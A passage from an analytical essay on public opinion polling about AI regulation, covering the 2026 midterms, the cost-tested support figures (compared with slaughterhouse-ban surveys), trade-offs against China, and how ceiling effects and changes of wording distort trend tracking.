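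The open question had shown no comparable rise by September. Gallup's table for that month has no separate category for AI, and the nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology", was at 1%. AI ranked low in other countries too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. People considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others.

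### AI in the midterm elections

Most voters in the American midterm elections of November 3, 2026 put other issues ahead of AI. According to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues. A few days earlier, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) had reported that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities.

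Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at a webinar that AI came last among the reasons voters gave for their choice, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when Cygnal asked voters which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, AI companies and data centres ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies.

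Local communities also held 41 votes related to data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, and the side opposed to development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review data centre projects.

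These results show that people will vote against data centres, but not necessarily because they fear AI. Voters also complained about electricity bills, water use and damage to the environment, and they might have made the same complaints about other industrial projects, such as aluminium smelters. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" places where nobody works, and some wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought broader anxiety about AI had influenced how people saw data centres. The places that voted were also not a random sample of the country, since a local vote is most likely where a project has already caused a dispute.

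Journalists disagree about how much AI affected the larger races. Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key contests, and that pro-AI political groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat, and a CBS News (2026) exit poll found that people who opposed data centres in their community voted for him. But they may have preferred Brown for other reasons, such as the economy, so the poll can't show that opposition to data centres won him any votes.

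### Does low priority mean little concern?

According to the title of Jain's piece, a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity "and don't care". Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger remains theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives.

In their poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but didn't name AI as one of their top two issues. That leaves only about 2% who thought extinction likely and named AI, or roughly 7% of those who thought it likely. Among other voters, about 5% named AI. The percentages are rounded, so the real difference may be slightly larger or smaller, but believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to make people hardly any more likely to name it as a top issue. Either many of them don't believe it very firmly, or asking people to name their top issues is a poor way to measure concern.

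Trippenbach and colleagues also think that warnings about extinction fail to move people. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast AI can improve, and find it hard to relate to a danger they have never experienced. When they tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and extinction had the least in every demographic group. Online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to AI. Some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, but their results don't favour campaigns that warn about extinction.

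People can also be seriously concerned about something that isn't among their first three problems. If everyone's greatest worry were the cost of living and everyone's second greatest were AI, AI would score 0% on an open question that recorded only one answer per person. Letting people choose more issues only partly solves this. In October, 79% of Navigator Research's respondents left AI out of their five issues, but about as many left out crime, and that doesn't show that four in five Americans are indifferent to crime.

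Open questions can also hide concern about AI under other headings. The warehouse worker might answer "jobs" when Gallup calls, and Gallup wouldn't know that he was thinking of a robot. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most people see AI as one of many things that make life harder and less secure. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, similarly said that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done.

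People may also have had little reason to base their vote on AI even if it worried them. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. A voter who thinks both parties would handle AI equally badly can't do much about AI by choosing between them. In the local votes on data centres, by contrast, a worried voter could choose an outcome directly.

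Low priority is therefore weak evidence that people aren't worried, but good evidence that worry about AI rarely decides how they vote in national elections. The modest level of everyday worry in 2023 was a better argument for the first side, because respondents didn't have to weigh AI against other issues. Since then, direct measures of worry and Navigator Research's measure of priority have both risen.

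Priorities can also change quickly once a danger becomes real. Jain compared AI with abortion. He said polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. If AI caused a visible disaster, many people who now rank it below inflation might put it first.

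## Cheap endorsement: agreement tested against costs and counterarguments

On most measures, far fewer people are seriously worried about AI than agree that it requires careful management. Some of the agreement may therefore be cheap endorsement, which people can give without sacrificing anything. A pollster can test this by giving respondents a reason to refuse, which should reduce support if the endorsement was cheap. The reason might be a drawback, such as slower development, a rival goal, such as staying ahead of China, or a counterargument, such as the claim that companies can test their own products.

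To compare results across subjects, it helps to calculate how much of the support survives:

share that survives = support with the cost or argument / support without it

If 90% of people support a rule but only 45% support it after learning its drawbacks, support has fallen by half. The comparison is most reliable when the pollster randomly chooses which respondents learn the drawbacks. If the two figures come from separate polls, differences in the respondents or answer options may explain part of the gap.

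### The slaughterhouse ban

In 2017 the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,094 Americans. Of those with an opinion, 47% supported a ban on slaughterhouses, or about 43% of the whole sample. In the same survey, 97% agreed that eating meat is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to choose, so nearly everyone who supported the ban must also have agreed with a principle it would violate. Later surveys found 39% to 43% support for a ban. Yet only around 1% of Americans appeared to be vegetarians, according to Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*.

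Some supporters hadn't understood the question. Norwood and Murray repeated the question at Oklahoma State University and asked supporters whether they had known that slaughterhouses are where livestock are killed, and that they couldn't eat meat without them. About 27% said they hadn't, and excluding these people cut support from 47% to 34%. The true share was probably higher, because it is embarrassing to admit agreeing with something you didn't understand.

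Rethink Priorities ran its own preregistered experiment in July 2022 with 700 Americans from Prolific. Everyone read a short explanation of what slaughterhouses are and was told that some members of Congress wanted to ban them. They also read that supporters of the ban think it wrong to kill animals, while opponents think people have a right to eat meat and consider current practices humane. Half of the respondents then had to explain their answer. After weighting, 7.9% of that half supported the ban (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 14.0%), compared with 20.4% of the other half (11.0% to 34.7%).

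Both halves of the sample read the arguments, so the experiment tested only the effect of asking for reasons. It doesn't show that hearing both sides cut support from about 40% to 7.9%. Even the effect of asking for reasons is uncertain. Without weighting, support was 11.5% among people who had to give reasons and 16.5% among the others, a gap of five points with a margin of error of about five. In a second survey of 2,698 people, everyone read the arguments and gave reasons, and 15.7% supported the ban, about twice the first estimate. Rethink Priorities suggests that this survey's questions about rat poison may have made people more sympathetic to animals.

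Together, these results put support between 8% and 20%, or perhaps a fifth to a half of its original level. The arguments probably contributed to the fall, but so could the mention of Congress, the explanation of what slaughterhouses are and the different answer options. No group saw the proposal without the arguments.

Responses also depend on which arguments people hear. Most people who eat meat presumably reject the claim that killing animals is wrong, and an argument about cruelty might have persuaded more of them. In 2021 the Sentience Institute asked people to choose a point between two views: that society should ban all animal farming to reduce harm to humans and animals, and that it should keep using animals to provide the meat people are used to. On a scale from 1 to 6, with higher numbers favouring a ban, the average was 4.12. Even with a reason given for each side, people leaned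 slightly towards a more radical measure than closing slaughterhouses.

A 2019 experiment better isolates the effect of personal sacrifice on agreement. Britton and Norwood showed some people the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses" and others the same statement with "and will stop eating meat" added. In a subset of about 1,500 answers, agreement was 26% without the extra words and 18% with them, so roughly 70% of the support remained. Opposition rose much more, from 37% to 58%, mainly among people who would otherwise have had no opinion.

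### Votes on animal farming and labels for DNA

Real votes don't settle which survey was right. In November 2022, 48% of voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, supported a ban on new slaughterhouses within the city, but the group behind the ban objected only to having one nearby. In 2024, nearly two thirds of Denver voters rejected a measure that would have closed the city's only slaughterhouse, though support was still higher than in either half of the 2022 experiment. But Denver is more liberal than the country as a whole, and its residents could have kept buying meat from elsewhere.

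Voters have accepted costs for milder measures. In 2018 almost 63% of California voters backed a law banning the sale of eggs from caged hens, although eggs from caged hens are cheaper to produce. This suggests that people are willing to pay something for animal welfare, and that the slaughterhouse ban lost support because it was so drastic.

In 2015 the economist Jayson Lusk, who then ran Oklahoma State's food survey, reported that about 80% of Americans supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA. Nearly all food contains DNA, so the label would be useless. About as many people wanted labels on genetically modified food. Similarly, Americans in 2018 gave practically the same answer about managing AI as about managing robots.

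Mentioning a cost might not have exposed the misunderstanding behind support for DNA labels. A label costs almost nothing to print, and many people might have accepted a slightly higher price for what they thought was useful information. Support for a policy can therefore rest on a misunderstanding even when people are willing to pay for it.

### Rules that slow AI down

In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall reported that 97% of American adults in a Gallup survey agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. When Gallup asked people in the same survey to choose between keeping rules and developing AI faster, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if it meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure.

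About 82% of the support remained when the question included a cost, far more than for the slaughterhouse ban. The original question was also easy to agree with, since the 97% could include people who would let each AI company write its own rules, an answer that 16% gave. The version with a cost was fairly easy to accept too, because it asked about maintaining rules, which sounds safer than introducing them, and combined AI safety with data security. Someone who cares only about the privacy of their medical records could have been among the 80% who agreed.

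The drop was even smaller in the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026. In that poll, 91% of Americans thought guardrails important, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, with 9% opposed. Support was only five points lower on the second question even though it gave people more to object to, since it specified that AI companies would have to act and that the standards would be independent.

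But many people don't see slower development as a drawback. For those who want AI to slow down, the phrase "even if it slows down AI development" is another reason to say yes. Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do, and 47% said slow down, while 30% said stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two answers or gave no opinion. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) similarly reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly.

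The people who don't want a slowdown are therefore a better test. Since 86% of the sample supported the standards and 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, at least 9% supported the standards without choosing either, which is about four in ten of the 23% who didn't ask for a slower pace. The true share could be much higher, but these figures alone can't show that most of them would accept a slowdown for safety.

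The survey that Vigers and Lall reported gives somewhat stronger evidence, because 79% of respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have held this view and also wanted to keep the rules even if they slowed development. These people had a reason to object to slower development but accepted it, at least when answering a survey.

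### Safety or innovation

People can agree with a general statement and still be divided over rival goals. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation" (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Support for this statement, whose wording is very close to the careful-management statement, was strong in all seven countries. It was stronger among people who thought AI was a high risk and among people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI. Both concern and knowledge therefore seem to play some part in agreement with general statements.

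The same people then took part in a conjoint experiment, which asks respondents to choose between invented options whose features vary at random. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed either to make people safer from AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation. The proposals also differed in who would develop the rules and whether these would be national or international. Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals.

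That figure makes the preference for safety look weaker than it was, because the two proposals in a pair had the same purpose about 43% of the time. In those pairs, the purpose couldn't affect the choice. If *p* is the share who chose safety in the other 57% of pairs, then

0.57 × (*p* − (1 − *p*)) = 0.12,

which makes *p* about 0.6. When people had to choose between safety and innovation, roughly six in ten choices went to safety. People who thought AI risky preferred safety more strongly than others did, which fits the concern reading.

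The other four in ten choices weren't votes against regulation. Even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale, so people who chose innovation may still have wanted rules, perhaps to help the industry grow.

Support also depends on which alternative the pollster offers. *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation. The institute presented the cases for and against regulation. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred a temporary ban to no rules by 63% to 17%.

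A newspaper could accurately report that 63% of voters preferred a ban to having no rules, but that figure alone would be misleading. Only 21% preferred a ban to standards, so at least 42% would choose a ban over no rules without preferring it to standards. Most of the support for the ban came from people who wanted some kind of rule and were offered no milder one.

### Falling behind China

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that such rules would let China overtake the United States. In December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). But the careful option didn't mention falling behind China, so voters could choose it and still expect the United States to lead. It also included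 the idea of being careful, the same idea that makes it hard to disagree that AI "requires careful management".

In April 2026, the American polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would prefer stricter rules even if this might mean giving up the lead in AI to China. A majority said they would, Swartz reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though they were less keen than Democrats. In an earlier survey by the firm, most voters had also wanted the United States to keep its lead.

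Respondents to the Politico Poll of September 2026 were less willing to fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether slowing down and potentially falling behind was acceptable to reduce that risk. If the split was about even, at least one respondent in eight saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity but did not find the slowdown acceptable.

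| Source | What people had to weigh | For caution | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% | 9% |
| Vigers and Lall | Keeping safety rules and developing AI more slowly, or fewer rules and faster development | 80% | 9% |
| Balara | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
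| Swartz | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority | Minority |
| Goddard | Whether slowing down and perhaps falling behind is acceptable | Split | Split |

Wording probably explains much of the difference between the last two polls. Change Research's respondents chose stricter rules even if that might mean losing the lead, and someone could prefer those rules while doubting that they would slow anything down. Politico's respondents had to accept both a slowdown and falling behind in order to reduce a risk, and some may have doubted that slowing down would reduce it.

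The two results may also be closer than they sound. Neither Swartz nor Goddard gives percentages for the trade-off, and a "majority" of 53% would be only a few points from a "split" of 49% to 46%. Party loyalty may matter too. Ortutay and Sanders reported that President Trump opposed slowing down AI because China would gain an advantage, and Politico found his voters especially keen to keep the lead.

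America's New Majority Project, a conservative pollster, asked the same people about AI before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for policies that limit rapid AI development fell from 66% to 50%, while support for developing it as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, so limits remained more popular. The project presented the result as a way to soften support for restrictions. It asked people to think about only one side before answering again, and some may have guessed which answer the pollster wanted.

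A person who turns against an American AI slowdown after hearing about China may still be seriously concerned about AI, because they may expect China to build the same dangerous systems anyway. In that survey, 43% agreed that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home, and 74% didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement to limit AI. A fall in support after the China argument is therefore weaker evidence of cheap endorsement than a fall after people learn that a rule would raise prices.

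### Hearing both sides at length

Most polls present an opposing argument in a sentence at most. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults a much longer briefing in the summer of 2025. They explained what AI is and described a proposal to require tests for new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as those on loans, jobs or medical treatment. Programs that failed wouldn't be approved for general use. Respondents then rated ten arguments that alternated for and against the proposal, ending with one against.

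Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each argument for the tests convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against them convincing. The most convincing opposing argument, at 69%, was that officials could build their own political bias into the tests. After considering the arguments, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it, so at least 48% must have favoured the tests despite finding the argument about biased officials convincing. This is hard to explain if people supported testing only because they had heard no reason to oppose it.

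The ratings could partly reflect acquiescence. At least 43% found both of the first two arguments convincing, although one was for government action to prevent harm and the other was for government action only after a problem had occurred. Some people may call any well-written argument convincing, but others may have seen merit in both, as Zaller and Feldman would expect. More people found the supporting arguments "very convincing" (33% to 47%) than the opposing ones (19% to 25%).

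The survey has no comparison group that judged the tests without reading the arguments, so it can't show how many supporters the opposing arguments won over. The briefing also compared the proposal to testing new drugs, which most people probably approve of. Only 70% rated the proposal above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", so at least 9% favoured it while considering it tolerable at best.

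Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, tested two framings of a more demanding proposal. In 2023 they asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, which an open letter had called for that March. Support was 69.1% when the question presented the arguments for a pause and 65.9% when it was framed from the critics' point of view. The gap was only 3.2 percentage points, though the critics' case may have been weaker than one an AI company would make in a real campaign.

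### Who would lose from a slowdown

The slaughterhouse surveys may be a poor guide to opinion about AI. A ban on slaughterhouses would take away meat, which most respondents eat regularly, while a slowdown in AI development would leave people with the chatbots they already have, and few would miss products that haven't been released. People may also feel more pressure to condemn cruelty to animals than to support a slowdown in AI, which would inflate reported support for the ban more than for the slowdown.

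The results so far support this reply. In the polls that allow a comparison, between three quarters and 95% of the support for AI rules or limits remained, against a fifth to a half for the slaughterhouse ban. Even most of the frequent AI users in the Annenberg survey, who would presumably lose most from slower progress, wanted more regulation. People may also be happy for AI companies to bear the cost. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in those companies' leaders.

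But if support is high because people expect to lose nothing, their answers can't show what they would do if a slowdown affected them. A patient might have to wait longer for a new drug, and a builder might lose work on a data centre. The pharmacist who expects AI to save lives would notice such losses more than most people. Polls usually mention slower development or China, which can both seem remote to someone thinking about their own household.

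Support for safety standards can last even when it requires little sacrifice. If most people really would lose little from the standards, they have little reason to stop supporting them. A warehouse worker who fears for his job might even gain from a slowdown in AI development, which would give him a good reason to keep supporting them. What people expect to lose therefore matters as much as whether they agree.

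### A cost that nobody has to pay

One weakness of all these polls is that respondents never have to live with the drawbacks they accept. Someone can tell a pollster that AI should develop more slowly without any effect on their job or their phone. Economists have often found that people say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real. A pollster also mentions a drawback only once, while opponents of a real measure can repeat it for months.

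Behaviour isn't always a better guide to what people want. Rethink Priorities mentions a "vote-buy gap" in which many people vote to ban eggs from caged hens but still buy them. They may be hypocrites, or they may be willing to pay more only if everyone else has to do the same. Similarly, someone could sincerely want stricter rules for the company that makes a chatbot but keep using it every day because giving it up alone would change nothing.

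Pollsters could at least tell randomly assigned groups that safety standards would add nothing, $2, $10 or $50 to a household's monthly bills, then compare support at each price. This needn't be expensive, because with a simple random sample, about 190 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 91% to 81%. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on the careful-management question.

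The local votes on data centres in November 2026 came closer to testing whether people would accept a financial loss, because a town that turns a data centre away may give up tax revenue and construction work. Opponents still won nearly all of these votes, but many of them may have expected to save money by avoiding higher electricity bills.

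## Tracking opinion when nearly everyone agrees

The share of people who agree that AI needs careful management may show little about how worried they are, but changes in that share could still show which way opinion is moving. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high still shows whether its owner is losing weight.

This is why Dreksler and colleagues put more weight on the trend than on the level in their 2023 survey. Suppose that bias adds *b* points to agreement in every survey, and that *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the true levels of agreement in two different years. Then

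observed change = (*t*₂ + *b*) − (*t*₁ + *b*) = *t*₂ − *t*₁,

so the bias cancels out. For this to work, four things have to stay the same: the wording of the question, the kind of people who answer it, the size of the bias, and what people understand by "AI".

Acquiescence partly cancels out when two surveys are compared, but not fully, because it only changes the answers of people who would otherwise disagree. If a share *a* of people agree with any statement, and true agreement moves from *t*₁ to *t*₂, the observed change is (1 − *a*)(*t*₂ − *t*₁). With *a* at 10%, a true rise of ten points appears as a rise of nine. Constant acquiescence therefore makes a trend look smaller but can't create one.

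### Eleven countries in early 2023

The survey took place in January and February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release. YouGov questioned 4,000 Americans online, and the British firm Deltapoll questioned 9,350 people in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The European sample included 3,144 Britons but only 438 Swedes, so Dreksler and colleagues weighted the European answers by population.

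The share of Americans who agreed that AI needs careful management rose from 83% in 2018 to 91%, and the share who totally agreed rose from 52% to 71%. In Europe, agreement rose from 88% in 2017 to 92%, and the share who totally agreed rose from 53% to 68%. The share of "don't know" answers hardly changed in Europe, unlike in the United States.

GovAI's own report on the 2018 survey put American agreement at 82% rather than 83%, probably because of rounding. Across the survey's three wordings, 52.2% totally agreed and 30.4% tended to agree. The sum, 82.6%, rounds to 83%, but rounding each part before adding gives 82%.

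### Where the American rise came from

The 2018 figure combines answers about AI, robots, and both together, but the 2023 survey asked only about AI. A fairer baseline is the 667 Americans who rated the statement about AI alone in 2018. According to GovAI, 84.4% of them agreed, so the rise was just under seven points rather than eight.

To find out what drove the rise, we also need the share who disagreed in 2023. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list the research group has kept updating, gives it as 3%, which leaves about 6% who didn't know. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two rows exclude "don't know" answers.

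| | 2018, AI only | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Totally agree | 54 | 71 |
| Tend to agree | 31 | 20 |
| Disagree | 4 | 3 |
| Don't know | 11 | 6 |
| Agree, among people with an opinion | 95 | 97 |
| Totally agree, among people with an opinion | 60 | 76 |

Total agreement is the product of two numbers:

agreement = share with an opinion × agreement among people with an opinion

In 2018, 88.9% of respondents had an opinion and 95.0% of those agreed, so overall agreement was 84.4%. If only the share with an opinion had changed, to 94%, overall agreement in 2023 would have been 89.3%. About five points of the seven-point rise therefore came from fewer people saying "don't know". The other two came from a rise in agreement among people with an opinion, from 95.0% to 96.8%. That second rise could be chance, because its margin of error is about 1.8 points even before weighting.

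The drop in "don't know" answers is consistent with greater awareness, but people may also have become less willing to admit that they had no view. Chatbots were in the news every day by early 2023, and people may have felt that answering "don't know" showed they weren't keeping up.

The same calculation gives a different result for the share who totally agree. If only the share with an opinion had changed, 57% would have totally agreed in 2023, but 71% did. About 14 points of the 17-point rise came from stronger agreement among people with an opinion. That change is far too large to be due to chance.

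A shift from "tend to agree" to "totally agree" fits growing concern, because a person who has become frightened of AI would plausibly change their answer that way. But the hospital pharmacist might make the same change after seeing what the new chatbots can do, simply because a more capable tool needs better rules. The roofer might too, since she would say a chainsaw needs more careful handling than a handsaw.

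### What else changed between 2018 and 2023

The American statement stays the same if we compare only the answers about AI, but the text around it changed. In 2018, respondents had just read five examples of what AI does, which could include blocking spam, translating languages or diagnosing skin cancer. The definition Dreksler and colleagues printed in 2023 has no examples. Someone who has just read about spam filters may see less need for careful management than someone thinking of ChatGPT.

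The American samples were fairly similar, since both surveys were online and matched respondents to census data. But 775 of the 4,000 people surveyed in 2023 had also taken part in 2018, and people who take a second survey about AI may be more interested in the subject. If these 775 agreed that AI needs careful management five percentage points more often than everyone else, they raised overall agreement by about one point.

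Changes in acquiescence can't explain much of the rise in agreement. If 10% of people with an opinion would have agreed with any statement in 2018, that share would have had to reach about 43% by 2023 for acquiescence alone to raise agreement among people with an opinion from 95.0% to 96.8%. The wish to look responsible may have grown more, because public warnings about AI make it clearer which answer sounds sensible, but nobody seems to have measured that wish in either year.

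People's idea of AI almost certainly changed between 2018 and 2023. In 2018, Americans recognised AI mainly in talking assistants and machines that move by themselves. By 2023, many had tried or read about a program that could write essays. Such changes are why Dreksler and colleagues call AI a "shape-shifting topic" in their 2025 overview. A person can have the same attitude to risk in both years and still agree more strongly in 2023, because the word "AI" had come to stand for something more powerful. Stronger agreement of this kind would be a real change in opinion about AI, but it wouldn't mean people had become more anxious.

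The American trend therefore holds up fairly well. Americans had become more willing to give an opinion by 2023, and those who agreed did so more strongly.

### Europe's rise and fall

The European trend is much weaker evidence because the surveys used different methods. The table also includes the European Commission's 2024 survey, which repeated the 2017 statement word for word.

| Time of survey | Method | Statement about | Totally agree | Agree in total |
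|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Home interviews | Robots and AI | 53% | 88% |
| January to February 2023 | Online form | AI | 68% | 92% |
| April to May 2024 | Interviews at home or by video | Robots and AI | 51% | 84% |

If these were one series, the share who totally agreed would have risen by 15 points in six years and then fallen by 17 in just over a year. Opinion could have changed that much, but it would be a strange coincidence for it to do so each time the method changed.

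The choice of countries isn't the reason. In 2017, 89% of people in the ten countries in the 2023 survey agreed, including 54% who totally agreed, almost the same as in the EU as a whole. These are population-weighted averages calculated from GovAI's table of the 2017 results.

Careless respondents could matter more. Deltapoll questioned 10,500 Europeans, and Dreksler and colleagues dropped the 1,150 who had failed both attention checks. If those people had picked one of the five answers at random, two in five would have agreed. Keeping them would then have lowered European agreement from 92% to 86%, turning a rise since 2017 into a fall. Dropping them was a routine decision and probably the right one. In the United States, this decision can't have mattered much, because the final 4,000 came from only 4,095 respondents.

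The 2017 and 2024 surveys are easier to compare because both used interviewers. The United Kingdom left the EU between the two surveys, but excluding it from the 2017 average lowers agreement by less than half a point. The best estimate is therefore that agreement in Europe fell by about four points over seven years.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because the 2017 survey was about digital technology in daily life and the 2024 survey was about work. According to the European Commission's questionnaire, interviewers in 2024 first described ChatGPT and AI that monitors and evaluates workers. They then read out nine statements, five of them new, in varying order.

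Responses to the other repeated statements also suggest that something about the survey may have changed. People were less likely to agree with each of the four repeated statements, whether or not it was favourable to AI. Agreement that robots and AI steal jobs fell by six points, agreement that they destroy more jobs than they create fell by eight, and agreement that they are good for society fell by five. If Europeans had become more relaxed about AI, that might explain the first two falls but probably not the third.

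Acquiescence may have declined. If so, disagreement should have grown in the same proportion for each statement, because the same share of people who really disagreed would have stopped hiding it. Disagreement grew by about a fifth for stealing jobs (from 24% to 29%), by about a third for destroying more jobs than are created (from 20% to 27%) and by about 70% for careful management (from 7% to 12%). A decline in acquiescence could therefore explain part of the fall in support for careful management, but probably not all of it.

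The same survey shows how a change of wording can make results from different years impossible to compare. The Commission reported that 62% of Europeans viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively, one point more than in 2017. But its questionnaire marks this question as modified. In the earlier surveys that Gnambs and Appel analysed, interviewers asked for people's view "generally speaking", without mentioning work. Someone may welcome a robot in a factory but not in a nursing home, so the one-point rise comes from comparing answers to two different questions.

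### Too little room at the top

A ceiling effect occurs when so many people already give the top answer that a question can't record much further change. Suppose that worry about AI follows a bell curve, and that people agree with a statement once their worry passes a certain level. Then suppose everyone's worry rises by the same amount, enough to raise agreement with a divisive statement from 50% to 66%. The same rise in worry would raise agreement with a statement that starts at 91% to only 96%, and with one that starts at 97% to 99%.

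A large survey could still detect a rise from 91% to 96%, because sampling error is also smaller when agreement is near 100%. With 1,000 people in each survey, the margin of error for that change is about two points, compared with four for the divisive statement. But a new survey method or a different rule about careless respondents can also move agreement by five points, at least as much as a real change in worry would at this level of agreement.

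Pollsters can learn more from the question by tracking the share who totally agree, as Dreksler and colleagues did. That share had much more room to grow in 2018, but it is running out of room too. By 2024 it was 83% in Sweden and 79% in Finland. A Swede who totally agreed in 2017 and has since become much more worried about AI can only give the same answer.

Gnambs and Appel found that Europeans became less comfortable with the idea of a robot helping them at work, a change that didn't show up in answers to the question about careful management. Average comfort, on a scale from 0 to 9, fell from 5.1 in 2012 to 4.2 in 2017, while agreement on careful management fell by three percentage points. Agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise, but this doesn't explain why it fell.

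### Questions with room to move

Other repeated questions give better evidence that worry has grown. AI Impacts lists two telephone polls by Monmouth University that asked whether people were worried that AI could threaten human existence. The share who were worried rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good barely changed, from 42% to 41%, so people can become more worried about a catastrophe without becoming more pessimistic about AI in general.

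Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The question is balanced and has a middle answer, and far fewer than nine in ten people choose any one option. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. The timing suggests that ChatGPT and the publicity around it contributed to the jump, although a yearly question can't separate their effect from that of other events between surveys.

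Anthis and colleagues ran the AIMS survey in 2021 and 2023, asking the same questions and recruiting Americans the same way both times. The survey measured each attitude with several questions. *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the results, reports that people saw AI as significantly more of a threat in 2023 than in 2021. Since the Monmouth, Pew and AIMS surveys all found growing concern about AI, some of the people who moved to "totally agree" between 2018 and 2023 had probably become more concerned.

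Recent changes are mostly upward too. Fox News found a rise in general worry, Gallup in fear of losing one's job, and Navigator Research in political priority. Someone who followed only the careful-management question would have missed nearly all of this, because agreement was already so high that it could hardly rise.

Even a good question can't track opinion reliably if the pollster or the wording changes. In early April 2023, YouGov found that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About a week later, support was 58%. The earlier poll had shown people a message in favour of a pause before asking, and YouGov then modified some of the questions. Opinion itself probably hadn't fallen sharply, since concern about extinction was 46% in both polls.

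Results can also differ when the statement is identical. In June 2023, 55% of Americans told YouGov they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Rethink Priorities put agreement at 59% the same week. In July, 70% agreed in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. That poll covered voters rather than all adults and also asked about many other dangers of AI. A journalist who treated the three figures as a trend would report a 15-point rise in under two months.

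International averages can also shift when the set of countries surveyed changes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026) describes a yearly survey by the polling company Ipsos that began in 2022 but hasn't always covered the same countries. On one question in the report, the global average was 54%, but Singapore reached 81% and Indonesia 76%. If a survey of 30 countries with that average dropped these two, the average would fall to 52% even if nobody changed their mind.

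### What a better tracker needs

A tracker should include at least one balanced question, because the results then have room to move in either direction. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans think federal regulation of AI won't go far enough, while 27% think it will go too far. Either figure could rise or fall by 20 points, and the gap between them could change by as much. Annenberg's question about regulation works the same way.

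A tracking survey should also measure how strongly people feel, using answer options that few people choose at first. "Extremely worried" leaves more room for measured concern to rise than "totally agree" does, and asking how often people worry leaves even more. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 4% of the questions in a large database of AI surveys were about emotions, so there are few established questions to copy.

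Several questions about the same attitude are better than one. Gnambs and Appel combined three questions about people's general view of robots, and the combined score had a reliability of about 0.78, meaning that roughly 22% of the variation was random error. If *r* is the reliability of a single question, the standard formula for three similar questions is

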